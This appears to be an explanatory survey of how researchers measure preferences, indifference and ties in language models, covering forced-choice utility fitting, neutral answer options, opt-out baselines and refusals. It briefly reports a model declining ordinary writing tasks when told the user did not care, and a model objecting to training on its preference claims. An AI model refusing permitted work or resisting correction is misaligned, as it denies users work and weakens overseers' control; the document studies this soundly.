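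Learning explains some of the switching. The share of people whose choices fit a strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last, while average decision times fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. Analysts who use response times to measure the strength of a preference therefore need to account for practice, or they may mistake slow early choices for close ones.

Some people chose one lottery from a pair in the first round and the other in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou later asked them which they now preferred, without telling them which they had chosen first. People named their last choice in 71% of cases and their first in 25.5%, and said they didn't know in 3.5%. If most of these switches had been random choices between tied options, people should have named their first and last choices about equally often. But they could not answer "equal", so the results don't show how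 many still regarded the lotteries as tied.

Deferral, unlike inconsistency, did not decline with practice. People deferred 98 times in the first round and 97 times in the last. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that this could reflect what Sen calls assertive incompleteness, which further thought does not resolve.

However, 192 of the 486 deferrals came from one pair of lotteries, which had probabilities such as 62.5% and 22.5%. Each lottery in this pair amounted to a coin toss between nothing and a lottery from another pair, on which people deferred only 59 times. In Aumann's model, anyone who can rank one of these pairs can also rank the other, because adding the same chance of winning nothing to both lotteries does not change which is better. Conflicting tastes of that kind therefore cannot explain why people deferred three times as often on the first pair. They may have found its probabilities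 harder to work with, or thought its smaller average winnings, £6 instead of £12, were not worth the effort.

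## How forced-choice studies of language models represent indifference

A language model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that two outcomes are equally good, so researchers have to infer indifference from its pattern of answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They write 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
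2. They select 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on outcomes that look close in utility and that they have not yet compared often.
3. They ask the language model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and calculate each outcome's win rate, the share of answers in which the model picks it.
4. They fit Thurstone's random utility model, which gives every outcome an average utility μ and a noise level σ.
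5. They check how well these utilities predict the answers to randomly chosen pairs that they left out of the fitting. They also count cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

Larger language models do well on these tests. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted the more popular outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

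Mazeika and colleagues also measure average confidence, the share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in each pair. It was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random respondent, since 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. They interpret rising confidence as "a form of emerging completeness", but a respondent can have one without the other. Someone who is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences and would score close to 50%. A job seeker who cannot rank many pairs of jobs, but settles every forced choice by averaging two weightings, would score 100% and also pass the tests of transitivity and fit.

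### How "always A" becomes a tie

The table shows how different patterns of answers turn into win rates for an outcome x over an outcome y.

| Pattern of answers | Picks x when x comes first | Picks x when y comes first | Win rate of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks x | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Always answers "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% |
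| Answers at random | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 | about 50% |
| Leans towards both x and "A" | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models learn to express indifference by always giving the same letter when they have no neutral answer. In pairs where confidence was below 70%, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders of the options produced utilities that predicted held-out answers much better across a wide range of models.

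Mazeika and colleagues' most intuitive example is a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o picked the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The content of the options clearly affected its answers, but these amounts are too far apart to establish a tie. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $4,000, it would look more like the job seeker with two weightings.

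A constant pull towards one letter could produce all of this evidence too. Suppose a preference for x adds d to the log-odds of picking x (the logarithm of the odds), and position bias adds b to the log-odds of answering "A". The win rate of x over both orders is then

½ × [Λ(d + b) + Λ(d − b)], where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With no bias, a preference of d = 1 gives a win rate of 73%. With a bias of b = 3, the model usually answers "A" in both orders and the win rate falls to 55%, so a real but modest preference looks almost like a tie. Averaging over both orders would still improve the fit, because it stops the bias from counting as a preference for whichever outcome came first. The better fit is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that "always A" means indifference.

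### Other reasons to pick a letter

A person given one of these questions might think its premise was flawed, or prefer to do nothing, and still write "A" because the form required a letter. Critics of the method argue that a language model's answer could be just as uninformative about what it would do in a real situation.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a respondent with no preference has to pick something, and that averaging turns these arbitrary picks into an even split. Averaging deals with the arbitrary choice of answer letter, but it treats every respondent without a preference as indifferent. A model that rejects the question, has no view or cannot rank the outcomes could produce the same even split. Letting the model answer "equal" or "it depends" might separate some of these cases.

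However, arbitrary answers cannot explain most of GPT-4o's choices. Its average confidence was 90.3%, so at most 19% of pairs could have been even splits, and only if the model chose the same option every time in all the others. The dispute is about how to interpret the even splits.

Critics also doubt that consistent answers to forced questions carry over to other settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different wordings and different labels, and with the questions placed in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results are evidence that the ranking is more than an artefact of one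 prompt. But every test asked about hypothetical outcomes, so none shows that the ranking guides a model's behaviour while it is doing another task.

The questions also don't specify what each outcome is an alternative to. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which already believes cancer has been cured might assign a low utility to "cancer has been cured". An even split could therefore mean that the model believes neither outcome would change much.

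### Why the fitted utilities have no room for a gap

Even with a different prompt, the method could not record the preferential gaps that Mazeika and colleagues mention in their definitions, because Thurstone's model cannot represent them. The model predicts each win rate from the difference μ_x − μ_y. A positive difference means a preference for x, a negative difference means a preference for y, and zero means a tie. No value of μ or σ can represent two options that are neither ranked nor equal.

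The fitting procedure cannot represent a language model's preferential gap directly, but it can fit the gap as noise. Suppose a model always picks A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A, but splits evenly between B and either version of A. The procedure can fit these answers by giving A and B the same average utility and assigning so much noise to B that the small improvement to A hardly changes its win rate against B.

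This no longer works if the researchers also include B+, an improved version of B. The differences μ_A+ − μ_B and μ_B+ − μ_A add up to the combined size of the two improvements, so they cannot both be small. If A+ beats A and B+ beats B 99% of the time, Thurstone's model implies that either A+ beats B or B+ beats A at least 95% of the time. The model would therefore be a bad fit for a respondent who chooses evenly within both of those pairs.

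Researchers would have to include an outcome and a slightly improved copy of it to notice the problem. The examples that Mazeika and colleagues list are mostly unlike one another and include no such copies. With outcomes like these, treating a gap in preferences as a tie or a noisy comparison can have little effect on the overall fit.

### Reading indifference from token probabilities

Sampling a language model's answer 20 times gives only a rough estimate of probabilities that the model computes exactly. The model produces text in small units called tokens. Before each one, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The sampling temperature controls how random the answers are. When it is 1, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B".

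*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) treats the logits of the answer letters as utilities. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios by giving a single letter, without reasoning first. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Equal probabilities for the two letters count as indifference. Buchanan and Foster could read the logits directly for the seven open models, but mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers for the five proprietary ones.

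Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" differently from economists, to mean the total probability that a model gives to the letters on the menu. Most models scored close to 1, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758. A model that splits its probability evenly between "A" and "B" because it cannot compare the portfolios would still score 1. A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is unwilling to rank them, since some models tend to put formatting characters such as asterisks before the letter. The score measures whether a model follows the answer format, and the method treats any answer in that format as a ranking or a tie.

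Buchanan and Foster also offered each portfolio against an exact copy of itself. These pairs are ties by construction, so an unbiased model should give each letter a probability of 50%. Their index for this test is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always gives the same letter. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means that its less likely letter received only about half a percent of the probability.

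This result is better evidence for Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation than the car example, because it shows that language models do repeat one letter when the options are equal. It does not show that the options are equal whenever a model repeats one letter. The result also means that raw token probabilities are a poor measure of indifference, since by that measure GPT-4o would strongly prefer a portfolio to its own copy.

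To correct for position, Buchanan and Foster ask each question in both orders and take half the difference between the two log-odds of answering "A". In the earlier example, with d = 1 and b = 3, the log-odds are 4 when x comes first and 2 when y does. Half the difference is 1, which equals the underlying preference d. Averaging the win rates shrank the same preference to 55%, so this correction is better at distinguishing a weak preference from a tie, provided the bias is equally strong in both orders.

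Even a corrected tie may not hold when another option is added. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two and checked whether the odds of choosing one of the original pair over the other stayed the same. All twelve models scored below the maximum of 1, from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability matters mainly for pairs near indifference. A measure of ties depends on those pairs.

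Another of their tests assumes that a tie exists. They improve a portfolio in steps, from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and look for the point where the model's preference reverses. All twelve models passed, but a respondent with a preferential gap could also pass if their choice rate rose gradually from 0% to 100% across the portfolios they could not rank against the reference.

### Whether fitted utilities motivate effort

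In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they choose in forced comparisons. They used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities for seven models. Some outcomes were policy proposals, and others were saving the lives of people of various religions, people from various countries, or animals of various species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

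Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the work without being shown which outcome the prompt had offered.

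| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | Model and task combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so preferred outcomes may have had a small effect, but one much smaller than that of an appeal for effort. The appeals improved the models' work, so the models were capable of doing better. Larger differences in fitted utility did not lead to larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

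Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference works as an incentive. This seems right for the models and tasks they tested, but it doesn't make the choices meaningless. A human translator might care which charity a sponsor supports and still translate equally well for either. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real. The promised outcomes did have some effect, because work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. However, the researchers picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this effect may come from safety training rather than from a general ranking of outcomes.

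The language models tested made about equal effort for outcomes at opposite ends of their forced-choice rankings. Such a ranking therefore predicts how a model will answer more questions of the same kind, but using it to predict effort requires separate evidence. It is also hard to check a fitted tie through behaviour, because equal effort for two outcomes would not confirm that a model is indifferent between them.

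## Letting language models answer "equal" or "it depends"

An even split in a language model's forced answers does not show that the model is indifferent, so some researchers have added neutral options, such as "equal", "it depends" or a "no preference" midpoint on a rating scale. Adding these options can completely change a study's results, but it is hard to tell whether "equal" means indifference and "it depends" means incomparability.

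### Lives in different countries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this ranking depended on GPT-4o having no neutral answer to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, three times in each order, for a total of 330 answers per rating scale.

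On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so all 11 countries scored the same. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers largely result from the question format and do not reveal stable preferences.

The two results are compatible, however. GPT-4o could have a slight lean that shows up only when it has to choose, like many people's preference for the lighter drinker in the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues. If GPT-4o had picked at random on the four-point scale, or always favoured the country listed first, averaging over both orders should have given the countries nearly equal scores. The midpoint answers show only that GPT-4o does not express this lean when it can choose the midpoint.

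Neutral answers make less difference in other tests. Khan and colleagues also had five models judge pairs of cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, using scales with four, five or six points. Only the five-point scale has a midpoint, but the average ratings on the three scales differed little (standard deviation 0.03 to 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1). *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to questions that test for social bias. Models used the option, but adding it rarely changed the measured bias by more than five percentage points, and sometimes the bias grew. A neutral answer removes a pattern entirely only if the model gives it in nearly every comparison, as GPT-4o did when comparing lives.

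### Sixteen values, stated and revealed

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested neutral answers on 24 language models. They wanted to know whether the values a model ranks highly in the abstract also win in concrete situations. Chiu and colleagues had already created the materials for this comparison, but Nottingham, a member of the *Mind the Gap* team, notes in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences* that Chiu's paper compared the two rankings for only two models.

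The materials cover 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. Chiu and colleagues took them from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Mahajan and colleagues measured each model's preferences in two ways:

- **Stated preferences.** The model compares two values without any context. With every pair in both orders and five wordings, there are 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions. The version with neutral answers also lets the model treat the values as equally important or answer that it depends.
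- **Revealed preferences.** The model reads 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, it is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action has one or more values behind it, and choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for the values behind the other action. Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, turn the wins and losses into a ranking.

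The dilemmas are also hypothetical, so "revealed" here means only that the model chooses between actions and not between named values.

When neutral answers were available, models gave them to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action, while versions of Mistral 3 8B gave neutral answers almost every time. Models also favoured different neutral answers. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends" to the abstract questions, while Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" to about 70% of the dilemmas.

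### How neutral answers change the correlation

Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Where the model could give neutral answers | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
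| Abstract questions only | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same models therefore look inconsistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent again, depending on which answers they are allowed to give. This happens because Mahajan and colleagues drop all neutral answers before ranking the values.

Suppose a model's forced choices in the dilemmas rank four values in the order truthfulness, care, privacy, creativity. When asked about the values in the abstract, the model always puts truthfulness first, but has no settled ranking of the other three. If it has to choose between any two of those three, some quirk of the wording leads it to pick creativity over privacy and care, and privacy over care.

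| Value | Rank in the dilemmas | Abstract comparisons won, forced | Abstract comparisons won, neutral answers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Care | 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Privacy | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Creativity | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The forced answers have a correlation of 0.2 with the dilemmas. Dropping the neutral answers removes the three arbitrary picks and raises the correlation to 0.77, even though the new ranking contains less information, since it puts truthfulness first and leaves the other three values tied.

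Now suppose the model can also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, and does so in every case but one, where it chooses care over truthfulness. Elo ratings usually start equal, so care moves to the top, truthfulness to the bottom, and the other two stay tied in the middle. The correlation with the stated ranking falls to −0.82. It would have been +0.82 if truthfulness had won that single dilemma.

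A correlation near zero when neutral answers are available everywhere is therefore not evidence that a model acts against its stated values. Mahajan and colleagues also call it an unreliable summary. But too little data may not fully explain the low correlation, because a model that gives neutral answers to 90% of the dilemmas still makes 300 choices. The dilemmas it does decide might be unusual, for example because one action is obviously more harmful regardless of the values behind it. Researchers could check this by ranking the values from a random 300 of the model's forced choices. If the correlation stays high, the low correlation is due to which dilemmas remain rather than how few there are.

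Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. This is plausible, but their forced condition reproduced the earlier protocol, which used wordings such as "Which is more important to uphold", so part of the rise could come from the change in wording. A cleaner test would keep each model's forced answers and remove only the pairs it answered neutrally when allowed to.

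Dropping both "equal" and "depends" answers also loses information. If a model answers that truthfulness and care are equal, its ranking should put them close together. Counting the answer as half a win for each would do this, but dropping it lets the two values end up far apart. Mahajan and colleagues exclude these answers because widespread ties would make it impossible to rank the values from 1 to 16, but a model that is indifferent between many values does not have such a ranking. They recommend that future studies represent neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

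More capable models had more similar stated and revealed rankings, but only in the condition that allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and no others. Across the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation between capability and similarity was 0.58 (p = 0.02). This is weak evidence, since the researchers tested three conditions and a different correlation measure gives p = 0.11.

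Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring the rankings closer together by giving each model its own stated ranking and instructing it to follow the higher-ranked value whenever two values conflicted. The effects were inconsistent, and the rankings of the Claude models moved further apart. One possible reason is that the instruction imposed a strict order on 16 values, although every model had given neutral answers to at least 48% of the comparisons used to produce that order. If a model's priorities depend on the situation, a fixed order will often conflict with them. The models may also have failed to apply a long list of rules.

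### Wording, position and training

Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, found that both large and small language models rarely gave neutral answers to questions about policies on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a country should use nuclear power or how the law should treat sex work. Models answered on a five-point scale from support for one position to support for the other. When they did take a stance, the models agreed with one another remarkably closely.

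*Mind the Gap* may have found higher neutral rates than Nikolaev because it offered different answers. The only neutral answer on Nikolaev's scale is the midpoint, which stands for indifference. A model whose view depends on a policy's details has no accurate answer, so it may pick a side. Nikolaev also found that models were often incoherent, so a low rate of midpoint answers does not mean that they have settled views.

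The position of a neutral answer may also affect how often it is chosen. In the abstract questions of *Mind the Gap*, "equal" is always the third answer and "depends" is always the fourth, so a model biased towards the last answer would choose "depends" too often. Reversing the order of the two values does not correct for this, because the neutral answers stay where they are. "Prefer not to answer" also came last in every comparison in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*.

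Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, found that models' tendency to favour "yes" or "no" reflects how the answers are ordered and worded, not shifts in moral judgement. Neutral answers such as "equal" or "it depends" could have a similar bias. Researchers could measure it with the method of *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (2026), which uses 1,235 subjective questions, five rewordings of the answer scale and six answer orders.

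Some neutral answers probably come from training. *IssueBench* (2025) measured the stance models take when users ask for help writing about political issues. GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses on 180 of 212 issues. That stance was for or against on 111 of them and neutral or ambivalent on the other 69, which tended to be politically contested. A model trained not to take sides may answer "equal" or "depends" on such issues even if its other choices show a lean. Training could also explain why GPT-4o answered "No preference" between lives in different countries, since most developers would want that answer.

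### When the given preferences do not settle the question

Nobody knows the correct answer when a model compares truthfulness with care, so it is hard to tell whether the model gives neutral answers too often. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking about other people's preferences. They gave each model a set of preferences and a question whose answer those preferences either determined or left open. This tests reasoning about incomplete information, not whether the model's own preferences are incomplete.

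For example, suppose someone ranks four fruits in the order apple, banana, cherry, date. They may well prefer an apple and a date to a banana and a cherry, or the reverse, but nobody can tell which from this ranking of single fruits. The apple ranks above both fruits in the second pair, and the date ranks below both.

Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. On questions like this, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when the other bundle had 20 items and the one they chose had only one. In another task, models had to rank four items, two of which were missing from the person's list, and the prompt ended with the words "if known". They should have ranked only the two listed items, but three models never did and Gemini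 did at most 20% of the time.

Models that could write and run code did no better on such open questions, because they built the same assumptions into their programs.

Letting models answer that information was missing helped on some tasks. In one, the model received a list of comparisons and had to work out whether a person preferred one item to another. A chain of comparisons can settle this by transitivity, but if no chain connects the two items, the answer is unknown. Gemini recognised more of the unanswerable questions when it could choose "there is not enough information to decide". Claude also chose this answer for questions that a chain did settle, so the option made it more likely to call a comparison unsettled but no better at identifying which ones were.

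Studies of models' own preferences could check for the same problem by including comparisons where a neutral answer would clearly be wrong, such as between saving ten people and saving only nine of them. A model that answers "depends" there as often as it does for truthfulness and care is probably not using the answer to express incomparability. Nielsen and Rigotti ran a similar check in people by having them compare a gamble with itself.

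### What "equal" and "depends" could stand for

The wording of the answers in *Mind the Gap* is ambiguous. One version of the "It depends" answer adds "cannot say without more details", and others add "cannot decide". A model could choose this answer because the question leaves out relevant facts or because the values are incomparable. In the dilemmas, "equal" means that both actions are "equally valid/invalid", so a model that rejects both actions could also choose it.

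A model with complete preferences over concrete options may also answer "depends" to an abstract question. Someone might readily put truthfulness first in a courtroom and care first at a deathbed, and still be right to answer "depends" when asked which value matters more in general. The Llama models fit this description fairly well, since they often gave neutral answers to the abstract questions but mostly chose an action in the dilemmas. Mistral 3 8B does not, because it remained neutral even when given the details. Its answers fit incomparability better, but they also fit a tendency to choose neutral answers whatever the question.

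The model may also prefer an option it wasn't offered. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromises and other alternatives to 307 moral dilemmas and found that both people and language models preferred compromises to either of the original options. A model that answers "depends" to such a dilemma may rank all the realistic options but dislike the two it was given.

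Comparing a model's neutral answers with its forced choices could help show what the neutral answers mean. Buchanan and Foster found that position bias affects models' choices between investment portfolios mainly when the two are close in utility. If "equal" means a near tie, models should use it mostly for pairs where their forced answer changes with the order of the options. "It depends" should be more common where a model's forced choices seem to follow several conflicting rankings, like those Chawla and colleagues fitted. If neutral answers are just as common for pairs on which all the rankings agree, they more likely come from wording or training.

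## When language models decline to choose or say they have no preferences

A language model can also decline to pick any of the offered answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to choose between writing a denial of the Holocaust and planning how to indoctrinate students with extremist ideas, it refused both and added that it had no hidden preferences between bad options. Neither the refusal nor the disclaimer shows whether the model would treat one task as worse than the other. Haiku also described the question as a test, so it might answer a real user differently.

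A model may decline to choose because it finds both options unacceptable, is repeating a disclaimer it learned in training, regards the options as equal, or cannot rank them.

| Reason for not choosing | Example | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Both options are harmful | The model will help neither to sabotage a car nor to harass a colleague | Does it choose "do nothing" over each task separately? |
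| Trained disclaimer | Asked which of two films it prefers, the model replies that an AI has no preferences | Does it reply this way whatever the options are, but choose when the question avoids the word "prefer"? |
| Indifference | The model says it would be equally happy to write either of two similar poems | Does a small improvement to one option settle the choice? |
| Failure to rank | The model cannot say whether it would rather discuss an ethical dilemma or invent a language | Does it stay undecided when either option improves slightly, although it prefers the improved version to the original? |

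A model that refuses two harmful tasks may still have complete preferences. It may rank doing nothing first, sabotaging a car second and harassing a colleague last, and refuse because doing nothing was not one of the options offered.

### "Do nothing" as a zero point

Anthropic included an option to opt out when it tested Claude Opus 4's task preferences, as described in the 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models (a developer's report on how it tested a model). The tasks varied in difficulty, topic, type and expected impact. Some were "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and others were "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". Anthropic showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. It then converted 75 rounds of choices into Elo ratings, using the average rating of the opt-out tasks as the zero point.

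Elo ratings need a zero point because, like Bradley–Terry scores, they predict choices only from the differences between options. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose doing nothing is rated 0 and two harmful tasks are rated −200 and −300. The model should choose the first task over the second 64% of the time, but it should choose doing nothing over the first task 76% of the time. Without the comparison to doing nothing, the 64% would look like a mild preference for a harmful task.

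Ratings were below zero for 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. When Anthropic combined the tasks with positive and ambiguous impact, 90% had ratings above zero. A rating close to zero is harder to interpret because, as with other fitted utilities, it could reflect either indifference or a failure to rank.

The zero point can also move, because whether a model prefers a task to doing nothing can depend on whether somebody wants the task done. Eleos AI Research, a group that studies AI welfare, tested Claude Mythos Preview for the system card that Anthropic published in April 2026. The model wrote upbeat corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It did not respond this way to other mundane tasks. An opt-out baseline therefore measures the model's response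 to the request as well as to the task.

### What changed in 2026

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 3,600 tasks, most based on real use, and 50 rounds of comparisons. Its description of the test doesn't mention opt-out tasks. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar tournament with 3,640 tasks and adds a second test, in which researchers vary one feature of a task, such as its difficulty, and measure how often the model chooses each version over a fixed set of reference tasks.

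The new test is better at isolating what makes a task attractive, but it compares tasks with reference tasks, not with doing nothing. It can show that a model chooses harmless tasks more often than harmful ones, but not that it would rather do nothing than do a harmful task. Neither of these two cards reports an equivalent of the 87.2% figure.

Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview both rank harmful tasks last. Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks, while Mythos Preview preferred harder ones, although the two models were given different tasks. Anthropic also varied the question for Mythos Preview. Most versions produced rankings that correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89, but the ranking from asking which task was most helpful correlated at only 0.48 with the ranking of preferred tasks, so the two questions are not interchangeable even when a model answers both.

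### Opting out and refusing the menu

If a model chooses "do nothing", its answer counts towards the ratings, but if it refuses to choose any of the options, most methods discard its reply or repeat the question. In the Claude Opus 4 test, only some pairs included an opt-out task. If both tasks in a pair were harmful, the model had to complete one of them or disobey the instruction. Anthropic does not explain how it counted refusals.

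Leaving the conversation is another way to reject a menu. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 talk to 850 simulated users and let it leave at any time. It left early most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help with violating someone's privacy, and least often when they asked for help with coding, legal questions or explanations of concepts. This pattern matches the task ratings, even though leaving didn't require the model to compare two tasks. Anthropic later gave some Claude models this ability in real use, for rare and extreme cases of persistent abuse.

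The ability to end interactions may matter less to models than their use of it suggests. Eleos found that Mythos Preview reliably mentioned wanting to be able to leave some interactions. But when Anthropic had five models choose between changes to their own treatment and a minor benefit to a user, the models chose the ability to end interactions over the user benefit only 23% of the time, less often than any other change.

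### Free text and structured output

Discarding refusals can distort the ratings of the tasks that a model least prefers. Suppose a model compares two harmful tasks 100 times, refuses 90 times and picks the first task in eight of the other ten. The first task's win rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 94%. If the model had answered all 100 times with the same win rate, the interval would be about 71% to 87%. The ten answers may also be unrepresentative, since something made the model comply those times.

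A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much this can matter. The options were the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks from the Claude 4 system card, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models were shown two options at a time and only had to say which they would do. In one version, they answered in free text, and another language model judged which option they had chosen, if any. In the other, they used structured output, which restricted their answer to one of the two options.

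With doing nothing set to zero, each task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but the sizes of the ratings often differed substantially. In free text, both models frequently refused to choose between disliked tasks, which left few answers and wide confidence intervals. Some ratings differed by more than those intervals could explain, so missing answers are probably not the only cause. Free text also gives a model room to reason before it chooses, which may contribute to the differences.

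Researchers can therefore be fairly confident about whether these tasks fall above or below zero, but not about how far. However, the ten tasks were at the extremes of Anthropic's list, and the signs might agree less often for tasks in the middle.

The experiment also compared sequences of two tasks, using structured output only. Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing, but rated sequences of the same tasks below it. If each task were worth more than doing nothing and their values added up, a sequence of two should have rated higher than either task alone. Haiku may treat extra work as a drawback, in which case rating a task above doing nothing means only that it would do the task once.

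### Where disclaimers come from

Developers often train models to avoid explicit value judgements, so "I have no preferences" may reflect that training and be weak evidence of how a model chooses. Most of the direct evidence concerns similar disclaimers about consciousness and feelings. Anthropic investigated why Mythos Preview often expressed uncertainty about its experiences by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a response. The functions frequently identified training data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious, as an influence. Anthropic thinks some of this hedging is appropriate but calls the model's attraction to the topic excessive.

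In interviews for the Claude 4 system card, Eleos found that simple changes to the prompt could make Claude Opus 4 either declare itself a person or dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. Mythos Preview was much less suggestible on these topics. A more stable disclaimer isn't necessarily more accurate, though, because training can make a model repeat the same answer.

Some models raise this problem themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked researchers to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states, and that Mythos 5.1 objected to any training that pushes it towards particular claims about its preferences, saying this would corrupt the evidence. These objections are also self-reports and may come from training too.

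Trying to remove a trained disclaimer can introduce a new bias. Choosing between its own treatment and a minor benefit to a user, Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own treatment 47% of the time when asked neutrally. This rose to 80% when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90% when a note warned that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The note may have removed a trained reluctance, or the model may have inferred from it which answer the researchers expected.

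Comparing words with behaviour avoids some of this difficulty. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) combines verbal and behavioural tests. Some of its experiments build on motivational trade-offs, which examine what an agent will give up to get or avoid something. If a model denied having preferences but regularly gave up points to avoid a topic, its denial would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Stated preferences can also be a poor guide. Eleos found that Mythos Preview reported its task preferences fairly consistently, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted its choices. For example, it said it preferred creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

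### Refusals in the UK AI Security Institute's study

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether five leading models' stated preferences predict their later behavior (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). They had the models compare every pair of 72 entities to which a user might donate money. Rankings from these comparisons correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models gave directly.

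The models then advised a user who had won $1,000 and was choosing between two of the entities. Their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the earlier rankings. But the "preference" question had asked which entity has "the most positive impact on the world", so a model with beliefs about impact and no preferences of its own could give the same answers to both questions.

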